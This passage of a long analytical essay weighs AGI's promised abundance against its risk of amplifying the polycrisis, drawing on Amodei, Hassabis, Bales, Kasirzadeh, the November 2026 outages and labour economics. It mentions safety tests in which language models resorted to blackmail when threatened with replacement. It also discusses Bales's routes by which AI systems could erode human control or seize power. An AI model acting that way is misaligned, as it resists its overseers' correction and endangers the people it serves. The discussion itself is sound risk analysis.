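Amodei expects the most from medicine. He imagines AI doing the whole job of a biologist, including designing experiments and directing robots or human assistants to carry them out. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. One of his examples is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that scientists adapted from the immune system of bacteria. They had known about the bacterial version since the 1980s but took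 another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. Amodei also notes that the same people often make several of these discoveries. He concludes that talent is the main shortage, and guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. That would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

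The CRISPR story is good evidence that biologists overlook things, but weaker evidence for a tenfold speed-up, because it comes from a list of successes. The list omits ideas that looked just as promising but failed in the laboratory, and more talent would have produced more of those too.

Clinical trials are an obstacle. Amodei says they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. Regulators approved the Covid-19 vaccines in nine months, but those trials took place in a pandemic, when many volunteers were exposed to the virus within weeks. Alzheimer's disease develops over many years, so a trial of a drug to prevent it would be slow however well the drug worked, unless researchers found an early sign of the disease to measure instead. Amodei says much the same about drugs against ageing.

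His predictions include the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He says the list isn't based on any rigorous method. He thinks cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more, and notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and would take almost 150 years to fall by 95%. His cancer forecast therefore requires AI to do more than compress a century of progress at the current rate.

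### What has reached patients

In a conversation at Stanford with the university's president, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said he wants the industry to stop talking about curing cancer "in the hypothetical" and do it (McDowell, 2026). His best example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Laboratories had worked out about 150,000 shapes in 50 years. DeepMind predicted all 200 million and released them for free, and three million researchers in 190 countries now use them. But a protein's shape is only a starting point for finding a drug, and Hassabis says there should be twenty AlphaFolds by now.

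In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. However, nobody's treatment depended on the answers, and a correct diagnosis helps only if a real patient describes the symptoms, gets the tests and can have the treatment.

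Rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs that Insilico Medicine found using AI, is closer to patients. In September, Insilico dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company seeks approval. The company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Amodei's timetable for a drug that works very well is about one year from start to finish, so even if rentosertib succeeds, its development will have been closer to the usual pace.

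Only the Swedish mammography trial, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January, shows a benefit in ordinary care. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Researchers do not yet know whether fewer women will die. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but chance could explain that difference.

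So AI already improves some medical care, and the early steps towards new drugs are getting faster. None of these results comes near a tenfold speed-up in medicine as a whole. They don't refute Amodei's prediction either, because it applies only once powerful AI exists, and a program that reads mammograms is weak evidence of what a general system could discover.

### Poverty and peace

Amodei is less sure that the benefits would spread. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Closing that gap depends on governments, corruption and people's trust as well as on technology. He is most hopeful about health, because campaigns have eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio. He thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

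Amodei describes what he calls a dream scenario, in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. The fastest-growing East Asian economies of the late twentieth century grew by about 10% a year. Amodei writes that 20% growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income in five to ten years. At that rate, an income of $2,000 would become about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so the region would come near China's level only at the end of that period. Population growth would make income per person lower than these figures.

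Amodei is far less confident about peace and democracy. Unlike a tumour, a hostile government can use AI to defend itself, and AI is likely to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to inherently favour democracy or peace. He proposes that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI by controlling chips and other supplies, then share the benefits with countries that support its strategy. Better health and education might then help, since both are associated with less support for authoritarian leaders. But he also points out that China grew richer without becoming more liberal. His path to calmer politics depends partly on prosperity and partly on winning a contest between states that could itself make politics more dangerous.

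He has since said more about the dangers. His January 2026 sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls it "deeply unclear" whether society's political systems are mature enough for such power (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). On a World Economic Forum podcast, he spoke of the hope of curing cancer, then warned of "immense and grave risks".

### How Altman and Hassabis describe abundance

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He wrote that with both, and good governance, people could "theoretically have anything else". He put governance in brackets, although it covers most of what separates abundant intelligence from a good society. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi objected that Altman was offering reassurance when the default is for things to go badly.

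Altman's statements in 2026 are more guarded. In a July interview, reported by 茄子 (2026) in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, he named chips and electricity as the main physical obstacles to abundant intelligence. He also said that the promised four-hour working week had never come and that people would be busier in a world with superintelligence. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* takes its title from a note by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman co-signed, went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman still aims for abundance, but he now treats human control as a condition for reaching it.

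Lichtenberg (2026) reports that in February Hassabis spoke of "radical abundance" and a new golden era of discovery after a turbulent transition of about a decade. At Stanford he compared AGI to ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He expects a "non-zero-sum" world, in which one person's gain no longer has to be another's loss, and thinks it will need a new kind of economic system. 程浅 (2026) reports in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* that Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* in October that AGI was two to three years away, down from his estimate of three to five at the start of the year. He also said that the public is not at all prepared, and that cures for serious diseases would do the most to win its trust.

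Even with abundance, people would still compete for some things. Ten people cannot all own the same house by the sea or hold the same public office, however rich they become. Some of the fiercest political conflicts are about status, territory and power, which more output does not increase.

Hassabis admits that nobody has worked out how to share the gains. He told the Stanford audience that the benefits must reach everyone and that the world needs concrete answers now. Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute in September to look for some of those answers, including ways to give everyone a stake in AI-driven growth (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Hassabis has a more definite plan for medicine. His drug company, Isomorphic Labs, hopes to cut the cost of developing a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less. It would earn money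 from drugs for diseases of rich countries, then look for cures for neglected diseases without needing a return. This is one company's promise, and it depends on a fall in costs that has not happened yet.

### Purpose when nobody has to work

If all of this succeeded, people might still ask what to do with themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this question in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a "solved world" with mature technology and good government, and sets aside whether humanity will reach it.

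Bostrom distinguishes losing one's job from a deeper kind of redundancy, in which much of leisure loses its practical point too. A person without a job can still exercise to get fit, study a language or put effort into raising a child. In a solved world, a drug could provide the fitness, a device could provide the language, and a machine might be the better carer. Bostrom thinks a good life could survive this. People could still have pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals, as players do in a game. Some purposes might even remain real because they depend on who does the thing. For example, a friend may want a visit from you, which a machine could not make for you.

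Amodei worries less about whether people will find meaning, which he thinks comes mostly from other people. He points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He finds the economic question harder, because he expects AI eventually to become so cheap and capable that wages could no longer support most people.

His answer about meaning works well for the loss of a job, but less well for Bostrom's deeper redundancy, in which people could get everything their effort achieves without making the effort. Present-day unemployment is a poor test of either view, since people who lose their jobs usually lose income and standing too.

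### The comparison with religious prophecy

Much older writings also describe a fallen world, a coming upheaval, a final deliverance and eternal life. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared ancient Jewish and Christian prophecies of the end with the work of writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to move their minds into machines. He found that both express dissatisfaction with the present world and hope for a perfect new one, where people would have new bodies fit to live in it.

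*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) divides the apocalyptic pattern into six stages: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, workers lose their jobs, a misaligned superintelligence threatens everyone, and a few technologists save humanity by solving the alignment problem. Thelot also asks who gets to be saved, since the people who describe this future are mostly rich Western men. He concludes from the similarity that the warnings about AI matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of ancient fears.

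Lindsay (2025) argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that AI companies have a motive to promote both the dream of paradise and the fear of catastrophe, because both can help them sell products and win regulations that keep out smaller rivals. He also accuses believers of contradicting themselves by expecting AI to bring both order and chaos, and says that anything follows from a contradiction. This charge is too strong, since a technology can bring order to one country and chaos to another. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero, but he means a single system that exceeds people in all areas, and Amodei's medical predictions require much less than that.

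A prediction can resemble a religious story of salvation and still be true. In the 1960s, health officials who promised to eradicate smallpox also spoke of an ancient scourge, a great struggle and a final deliverance, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Their promise was credible because they had a vaccine that worked and a plan for delivering it. Amodei calls it dangerous to see practical goals in religious terms, and he makes predictions that people can check, such as how far cancer deaths will fall.

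The comparison is still a useful warning about audiences. If people find stories of doom and deliverance attractive whatever the evidence, then neither the number of believers nor the confidence of someone with shares to sell is much evidence that a story is true. The reply also leaves Thelot's question about who gets saved unanswered, because that question concerns distribution, the step that Hassabis admits nobody has solved.

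### One capability for many crises

Governments usually deal with connected crises separately, with different experts and competing budgets. A remedy for one can contribute to another, as when pandemic spending helped cause inflation. With AGI, people could apply the same system to all of them. Copies of it could work on a malaria vaccine, a cheaper battery and a hardier crop at the same time, without taking scientists away from any of these projects. Hassabis has this in mind when he talks about "root-node problems", whose solutions make it possible to solve many others. The copies would still compete for chips and electricity, but a country can add both much faster than it can train scientists.

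The links that make a polycrisis worse could then allow progress on one crisis to ease others. Disease keeps people poor, and poor countries cannot afford to fight it. A malaria vaccine would make workers more productive, and their taxes could pay for clinics that prevent other illnesses. Better treatment of the diseases of old age would relieve pressure on both health systems and public budgets. Cheaper clean energy would lower household bills and ease the climate crisis.

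Amodei reports that an extra half to one percentage point of productivity growth a year, well short of explosive growth, would transform the finances of America's pension and health programmes for older people. The lower figure roughly matches Georgieva's forecast for AI's effect on world growth, so relief on that scale could arrive well before AGI remade the whole economy.

A world without AGI would still face its present crises. Hassabis says he would be much more worried about climate, energy and disease if he did not expect AI to help, and anyone who wants to delay AGI has to count the people whom earlier cures would have saved. The case for AGI is strongest where ignorance or cost is the main obstacle, as with disease and clean energy. It is much weaker for war and political distrust, where people on every side can use the same capability against one another.

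## The argument that AGI would amplify existing crises

AGI could cure diseases and still leave the world worse off if it also caused several kinds of harm that reinforced one another. It could do this without starting a new crisis, by adding to the pressure on societies that are already struggling or by making them less able to cope. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) breaks this argument into steps. A threat model is a systematic account of how something could go badly wrong, and Bales argues only that this one is plausible enough to investigate. He compares his approach to that of NASA engineers, who work through possible failures before a space mission without having to show that any of them will happen.

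### What Bales assumes

The best-known arguments that AI could destroy humanity involve a single, extremely capable system that seizes power. Bales asks what could go wrong before any such system exists. He assumes three things about the coming decades:

1. Many people and institutions share power. AI may concentrate it to some degree, but no government or company becomes strong enough to defy the rest of the world together.
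2. Change speeds up and people often adapt badly, but they can still follow events and respond, at least with the help of AI tools.
3. AI agents become common, but none has limitless ambitions. A military drone may pursue a target by itself, but no AI tries to conquer the world for raw materials.

AI also comes to match or exceed human performance at many tasks and becomes central to the economy, armies and research. This is close to AGI, without a sudden leap to something far beyond it.

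Bales doesn't defend these assumptions. His argument applies only if the future starts out this way, and some of the growth scenarios would rule out that start. In Robin Hanson's economy that doubles every week or two, for example, people could hardly keep up. Bales replies that even a short period fitting his assumptions could matter a great deal, because societies would have to get through it before anything stranger happened.

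### The harms

The model consists of three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will interact so that their combined effect is much greater than the sum of their separate effects, and the combined effect will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Some of the harms come from misuse. Criminals and hostile states could use AI to break into computer systems, trick people into giving up passwords, monitor whole populations, write disinformation for particular audiences, or get expert help with biological weapons. To illustrate the possible costs, Bales cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Other harms could happen without malice. AI might cause more accidents than the people it replaces but be cheap enough that companies use it anyway. Or it might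 fail less often but be so central to other systems that one failure brings them all down. It could also reduce wages and employment, and concentrate wealth among a few people and countries.

The evidence for these harms is uneven. Bales called the hacking abilities of language models rudimentary in his article, which he finished in February 2025, but that description is out of date. In November 2026, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that AI had helped find sweeping vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and a bug in Java, which large companies depend on. On the other hand, Bales thought disinformation campaigns had probably had little effect on election results so far. His argument only requires that enough of the harms on his list occur and interact.

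### How one harm makes another worse

Some harms could make particular others worse. For example, hackers could steal the designs of weapons that other people had developed with AI, and people who feel shut out by inequality might be more receptive to disinformation. But Bales relies mainly on the more general claim that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with problems of any kind, so every other harm does more damage. In the Cascade group's terms, AI would add to the stresses that leave a system vulnerable to the next trigger.

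Bales describes four ways this could happen. In one, unemployment and inequality could break the social contract, the understanding that people support a system because it also works for them. He draws on work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson to argue that the resulting unrest weakens governments.

Repeated harms could also exhaust a society. Every cyberattack or accident takes up money, experts and attention that could have gone elsewhere. During the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic, Britain's health services had little capacity for anything else. A series of disasters can also produce "disaster fatigue", in which people become defeatist and institutions stop working properly, so even the remaining resources do little good.

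Rich and powerful people might not notice these crises getting worse. A public hospital's failure matters less to someone who can pay for a private one, and violence matters less inside a gated community. If the people most able to act suffer least, they have less reason to do so. And if disinformation spreads while society is changing unusually fast, people may be unable to agree on what is going wrong, let alone what to do about it.

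The argument about exhaustion is the most convincing of the four because it requires no special theory of politics. A government with a fixed number of security experts cannot send the same ones to two emergencies at once. The argument about elites has clearer limits, because money protects people much less from a pandemic or a long power cut than from a bad hospital. Crises can also make societies more capable. Bales acknowledges in a footnote that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms from AI.

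Some of these effects could form feedback loops. Disinformation might disrupt the economy and raise unemployment, unemployment might leave people alienated, and alienated people might believe more disinformation. The total damage depends on how much harm each round adds compared with the one before. If each round adds half as much, the total approaches twice the original harm. If each adds 90% as much, the total approaches ten times the original, and if each adds just as much, the total grows without limit. Bales says that loops are most worrying when they fade slowly, but nobody has measured how quickly this one would fade.

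### What if AI also helps society cope?

Suppose AI causes three harms, each of which would do 10 units of damage by itself. If they did not interact, the total damage would be 30 units. Now suppose that each harm reduces society's capacity to handle each of the others by 20% of its normal level. Society then faces each harm with 60% of its usual capacity. If damage is inversely proportional to capacity, so that half the capacity means twice the damage, each harm does 10/0.6, or about 16.7, units of damage, and the total rises to 50.

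But AI might also increase capacity. If it raises capacity by half, the total damage from the three harms is about 33. If it doubles capacity, the total is 25, which is less than it would have been with no interaction. The table extends the calculation to more harms of the same size.

| Number of harms | Cost with no interaction | Cost with interaction | AI also raises capacity by half | AI also doubles capacity |
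|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 33 | 25 |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | 67 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 167 | 125 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Bales's worry. Going from three harms to five raises the cost fivefold, and doubling capacity no longer offsets the interaction. The steep rise depends partly on how the reductions combine. If each harm removed 20% of the remaining capacity instead of 20% of the normal level, five harms would cost about 122 rather than 250.

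Bales notes that AI could strengthen cyber defence, catch fraudulent emails, detect disinformation and make governments more capable. He sets these benefits aside because he wants to understand the scenarios in which things go most badly wrong, and he expects harm to dominate in those. He recognises that a full assessment would have to show that AI's benefits won't prevent the harms, which he considers plausible but does not argue for.

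This is a reasonable way to find out whether a disaster is possible. NASA plans for failures even when a rocket will probably work. But this approach can't show that AGI would make the world's crises worse on balance, because the answer in the table depends on the last two columns. Anyone who cites Bales as evidence that it would needs a separate argument about capacity.

Timing and location could partly explain how AGI would amplify existing crises. If the harms arrive several years before the benefits, society will face them in the meantime without those benefits to offset them. Charles Jones's point about weak links gives some reason to expect this delay. Extra capacity may also end up in the wrong place. A bank that uses AI to stop fraud does nothing for a hospital that still runs old software. Neither point shows that the harms would outweigh the benefits in the long run.

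### From crisis to permanent catastrophe

Bales describes three routes from a polycrisis to an existential catastrophe. He drops his starting assumptions here because they describe the world before the crises have affected it.

One way AGI could amplify existing crises is through extreme concentration of power. In this scenario, a small group gets most of the benefit from AI, keeps control with the help of surveillance and autonomous weapons, and uses its power to gain more, while weakened institutions cannot stop it. If such a dictatorship lasted long enough, humanity could lose most of the good future it might have had.

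People could also lose control without anybody taking it from them. Companies and governments would let AI make more decisions because it was faster and cheaper, and those that refused would lose to their competitors. Eventually AI systems could be making most of the decisions that shape society. Many would serve narrow interests, such as making one company richer at the expense of others. They might also pursue things that are easy to measure instead of things that people value. Bales uses the example of academics who raise their citation scores by publishing flawed papers, which other researchers cite to correct the mistakes.

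Governments already chase growth figures, and companies already pursue narrow interests. Bales gives several reasons why AI could make this worse. Fewer people might benefit, human preferences would have less influence, and more capable systems could do more damage. Nobody has lived in a society run by AI, so people have less idea what to expect from one than from a society run by humans. If people disliked the result, no single country or company could easily withdraw, because the rest would overtake it.

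The last route is the familiar one, in which AI systems deliberately seize power. Bales thinks a polycrisis would make it easier for them to succeed, though he offers no new argument that they would want to seize power. They might already control much of the economy, and a divided society would be slower to notice the danger and organise a response. Concentrated power is also easier to capture. Some historians use this to explain why the Spanish conquered centralised societies in South America more easily than the dispersed ones of North America.

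These routes are in some tension with the mechanism that leads to them. Harms interact because AI weakens states, but a permanent dictatorship needs a very strong state. Bales suggests that AI could weaken some states and strengthen others, or that a weakened state could fall to a coup whose leaders then use AI to tighten control. Both are possible, but each requires more than a general decline in state capacity.

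The claim that the harm would be permanent has the least support. The polycrises of the 1970s and of 2008–09 did lasting damage, but neither destroyed humanity's long-term potential, and Bales himself calls this part of the argument speculative. The first two claims could be true without it. Harms from AI could interact and make life much worse for decades without permanently destroying humanity's potential, and that would be enough to prevent the promised abundance.

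### Accumulation, and AI as the main source

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a danger.

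Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. In her account, a disturbance begins in one place, spreads along connections, grows through cascades or feedback, and may push the whole system past a threshold. Bales asks how harms weaken a society's ability to respond, while Kasirzadeh concentrates on how they spread between economic, political and military systems.

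Her main example is a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fake material has made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and old disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and regional conflicts become larger wars.

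The story explains the idea vividly, but the trigger is too large to test it. Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that a fragile society could collapse after a modest shock. A simultaneous blackout on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the reader can't tell how much of the collapse comes from years of accumulated damage.

She answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, and points to the global spread of Covid-19. The pandemic shows that a shock can reach everyone, but not that recovery would be impossible, and most economies did recover from it. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions. She accepts that the complexity is real and says regulators should monitor it, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She acknowledges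 that researchers still have to develop models of these feedbacks, test them against history and find reliable warning signs. Until they do, the hypothesis is a good reason to look for accumulating harm, but it is little help in judging how close a society is to collapse.

In 2023, the financier George Soros made the much bolder claim that AI was the main source of the polycrisis, ahead of climate change and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The timing counts against this claim, because the pandemic, the invasion and the rise in inflation had all begun before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Earlier AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on social media, may have made politics angrier, but it didn't cause the virus or the war. Bales and Kasirzadeh avoid this problem because their arguments are about harms AI could do later.

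### An amplifier of human conflict

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that AGI would be dangerous because it would amplify conflicts people already have. They call this risk "endogenous", meaning that it comes from inside the system rather than from an outside shock such as an asteroid.

In safety tests, some language models have resorted to blackmail when researchers gave them conflicting goals or threatened to replace them. Sornette and his co-authors see this behaviour as learned from people rather than as a sign of alien desires. Models learn from an enormous record of human behaviour, which contains plenty of cooperation but also ultimatums, unequal treaties and threats. Under pressure, they may reproduce methods that have worked for people in similar situations.

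The paper argues that humanity has never agreed on its goals. People want economic growth and a stable climate, national independence and global cooperation, and they often can't fully have both. It cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, from economics, which proves that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Societies have lived with such conflicts because decisions took time, information moved slowly and failures in one place often stayed there. AGI would remove much of this delay, so conflicts that people once managed over decades could become acute crises.

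For example, a government can promise both cheap energy and lower emissions and put off the hard choices for years. If AI let it build in two years what now takes twenty, it would have to choose much sooner. But the faster construction might also include enough clean power to make the choice easier.

Sornette and colleagues support their case with events in which speed or tight connections made things worse. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs that reacted to one another within milliseconds sent American share prices plunging. They also cite the financial crisis of 2007–08, the failure of highly efficient supply chains during the pandemic, and a false nuclear alarm in the Soviet Union in 1983. These cases show that speed and tight connections can make things worse, but they don't show how often speed does more harm than good, because the list contains only failures.

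The paper also predicts that accelerating growth will lead to a major global transition around 2050, give or take 20 years. This prediction is weak evidence for the amplifier argument. It comes from fitting accelerating curves to population and economic data, much like the forecasts in growth economics, and a window from 2030 to 2070 is so wide that many different upheavals could seem to confirm it.

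Sornette and his co-authors concede that amplification does not always destabilise. When everyone gets the same powerful tool for a simple, well-defined contest, it can reduce the advantage of the strongest. They expect the opposite in real economies and international politics, where new technology keeps creating new things to compete over and a few well-organised groups tend to exploit them first. That has often happened, but the paper doesn't compare how often new technologies have concentrated power with how often they have spread it.

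Their advice conflicts with part of the case for abundance. They want governments to preserve some delays, such as waiting periods and several stages of approval before AI makes irreversible decisions. Dario Amodei counts laws, habits and slow institutions among the obstacles to powerful AI improving the world. Both could be right about different delays. People would die if paperwork held up an effective malaria vaccine for two more years, but waiting two more minutes before launching a missile could save lives.

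### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures in November 2026 offers an early test of these ideas. In outline, AI finds flaws in software, organisations hurry to install corrections known as patches, and some patches cause new faults that stop services from working. Attackers add to the hurry because they can learn about a flaw from the patch that repairs it, and Google reported that hackers were using language models to do this. An organisation that spends a week testing a patch may therefore give attackers a week to exploit the flaw.

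Officials and companies gave these explanations for the main disruptions, most of them as Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported them:

| Date | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365, including email | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
| 13 November | The US air traffic communications network | Incompatible routers, after an upgrade from copper to fibre |
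| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase payments | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A failure in the airline's own system |
| 17 November | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott's website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance connected with PHP patches |

Only the NSA's outage clearly fits the whole chain. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not "come back up" as expected after patching that followed October's alert about PHP vulnerabilities, which AI had helped find. The NSA said the network went down during scheduled maintenance, which is compatible with his account. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed,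 people familiar say*).

At least three of the other failures also followed system changes, but those changes were not necessarily security patches, and even a security patch may have nothing to do with AI. Microsoft said that neither AI nor AI agents had caused its outage, but it did not explain what its summer fix was for.

The most disruptive failure seems to have been unrelated to AI. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that instability spread through 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports, and that the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the country. The stop lasted more than four hours, the longest of its kind in 25 years. CNA's *L3Harris blames router 'incompatibility' in US ground stop* (2026) reports that it disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers.

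L3Harris (2026), the contractor responsible for the network, announced on 30 November that it had worked with its suppliers and the aviation agency to find the cause. It blamed two incompatible types of router. Replacing a copper cable with optical fibre made the problem worse, and a flood of messages overwhelmed the network. L3Harris has an interest in how people divide the blame. Burke (2026) reports in *‘Incompatibility Between Two Different Network Routers’ Caused FAA Air Ground-Stop Network Shutdown* that another supplier, HPE, insisted its own device had worked exactly as configured. Neither company's account involves AI, but the incident shows how a local fault can spread through a tightly connected system, and that part of the amplifier argument applies with or without AI.

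Many people suspected an attack. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) stated that the administration saw no sign that a coordinated attack, a foreign state or any other malign actor was behind the outages. The companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected. The FBI's deputy director told a congressional hearing on 18 November that agents had found no malicious activity. Hackers did breach an unclassified CIA system around the same time, but nobody has connected that breach with the outages.

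Officials had been less consistent earlier. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) recalls that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had cited unnamed technology executives in saying on television that AI might be responsible for the grounding of flights. By the hearing, he was "98 percent confident" that foreign adversaries were not involved. The two statements are compatible, since AI could contribute to an outage without any attack, but they help explain why many people didn't believe the official account.

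At the same hearing, Clayton gave the best argument for a weaker connection between the outages. He said organisations were patching and upgrading systems faster because of advances in computing, and that many networks combined equipment from different decades. If he is right, the outages could share a background cause even though none set off another. In the Cascade group's terms, that would be a common stress, far short of a polycrisis.

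A few outages close together can't establish that AI is making them more common. Large companies had software failures long before AI could find security flaws, and a cluster can occur by chance. A better test would be to compare how often security patches caused failures before and after AI began finding flaws in large numbers, and to count the attacks those patches prevented. Prevented attacks are much harder to observe than failures such as grounded planes, and would appear in the capacity columns of the table above.

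Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says that AI is better at exploiting software flaws than at repairing them. As long as that remains true, finding flaws faster will create more work for defenders than it saves. This is a small-scale example of Bales's exhaustion mechanism. If AI became equally good at writing and testing patches, the same discoveries could make software much safer.

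### Many unreliable agents

In *AI and the Polycrisis* (2026), a blog post for the Danish research project ADD, Alf Rehn, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that both enthusiasts and pessimists picture AI as too unified. Enthusiasts imagine one system that solves the world's problems, while pessimists imagine one that pursues the wrong goal. He says today's AI is an enormous number of skilled but forgetful agents that repair some things and break others. He compares them to the Minions, the eager and destructive helpers in a series of animated films.

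Rehn's criticism doesn't apply to Bales, who rules out a single dominant AI from the start, or to Kasirzadeh, whose accumulative risk comes from many systems. The outages, Rehn's opening example, also support him less than he suggests. He blames them on a reckless rush to repair flaws that AI had found, but officials have attributed only the NSA's failure to such patching, and there is no evidence that AI agents wrote or installed the patches.

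His general point is stronger than the example. The sharp drop in GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at higher reliability suggests that an agent that impresses people in a demonstration may still make frequent mistakes at work. Even rare mistakes add up. If 100 million agents each did ten tasks a day, and one task in a million caused a serious fault, that would be 1,000 serious faults a day.

The danger from AI agents' mistakes depends on whether those mistakes are independent. Independent mistakes would mostly cause local problems, which other people and systems could work around while engineers fixed them. But many agents run on the same few models, so a weakness in one model could appear in thousands of organisations at once and stop hospitals, banks and airports on the same morning.

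## Jobs, incomes and financial stability

Bales expects unemployment and falling wages, among other harms, to weaken a society's ability to deal with its other problems. Yet machines have taken over people's work for more than two centuries, and most working-age adults in rich countries still have jobs. Economists explain this by dividing work into tasks, and the same approach shows how AGI could change that.

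### The task model

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. Making a shirt, for example, involves design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales. When machines take over the weaving, weavers lose work (the displacement effect). Shirts also become cheaper to make, so firms sell more of them and need more designers and salespeople (the productivity effect). Over time, new tasks appear that people do better than machines, such as designing shirts on a computer, and these bring labour back into production (the reinstatement effect).

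Employers' total spending on labour equals output multiplied by the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers. Automation always lowers the labour share in the industry where it happens, but workers as a group still gain if output rises enough to make up for it. For this reason, Acemoglu and Restrepo worry less about brilliant machines than about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which replace people while barely raising productivity.

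Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, each receiving 1% of all spending, and people do 60 of them. The government taxes workers' income at 25% and machine owners' income at 10%.

| What happens | Output | Tasks people do | Workers' income | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 60 | 19.0 |
| Machines take 12 tasks, with a small gain in output | 110 | 48 | 52.8 | 18.9 |
| Machines take 12 tasks, with a large gain in output | 130 | 48 | 62.4 | 22.4 |
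| Small gain, then 12 new tasks for people replace 12 old machine tasks | 115 | 60 | 69.0 | 21.9 |
| Small gain, but AI does the 12 new tasks too | 120 | 48 | 57.6 | 20.6 |
| AI does 90 of the 100 tasks | 300 | 10 | 30.0 | 34.5 |

The output figures are invented. For workers to earn as much as they did at the start, output has to reach 125 if people do 48 tasks and 600 if they do only 10.

Cases like nineteenth-century American farming make economists optimistic about automation. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, the labour share in agriculture fell from 33% to 17% between 1850 and 1870. But work moved to industry, where the labour share was higher and still rising, and total demand for labour grew. New tasks also nearly offset displacement after the Second World War. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement lowered American labour demand by 0.48%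 a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%.

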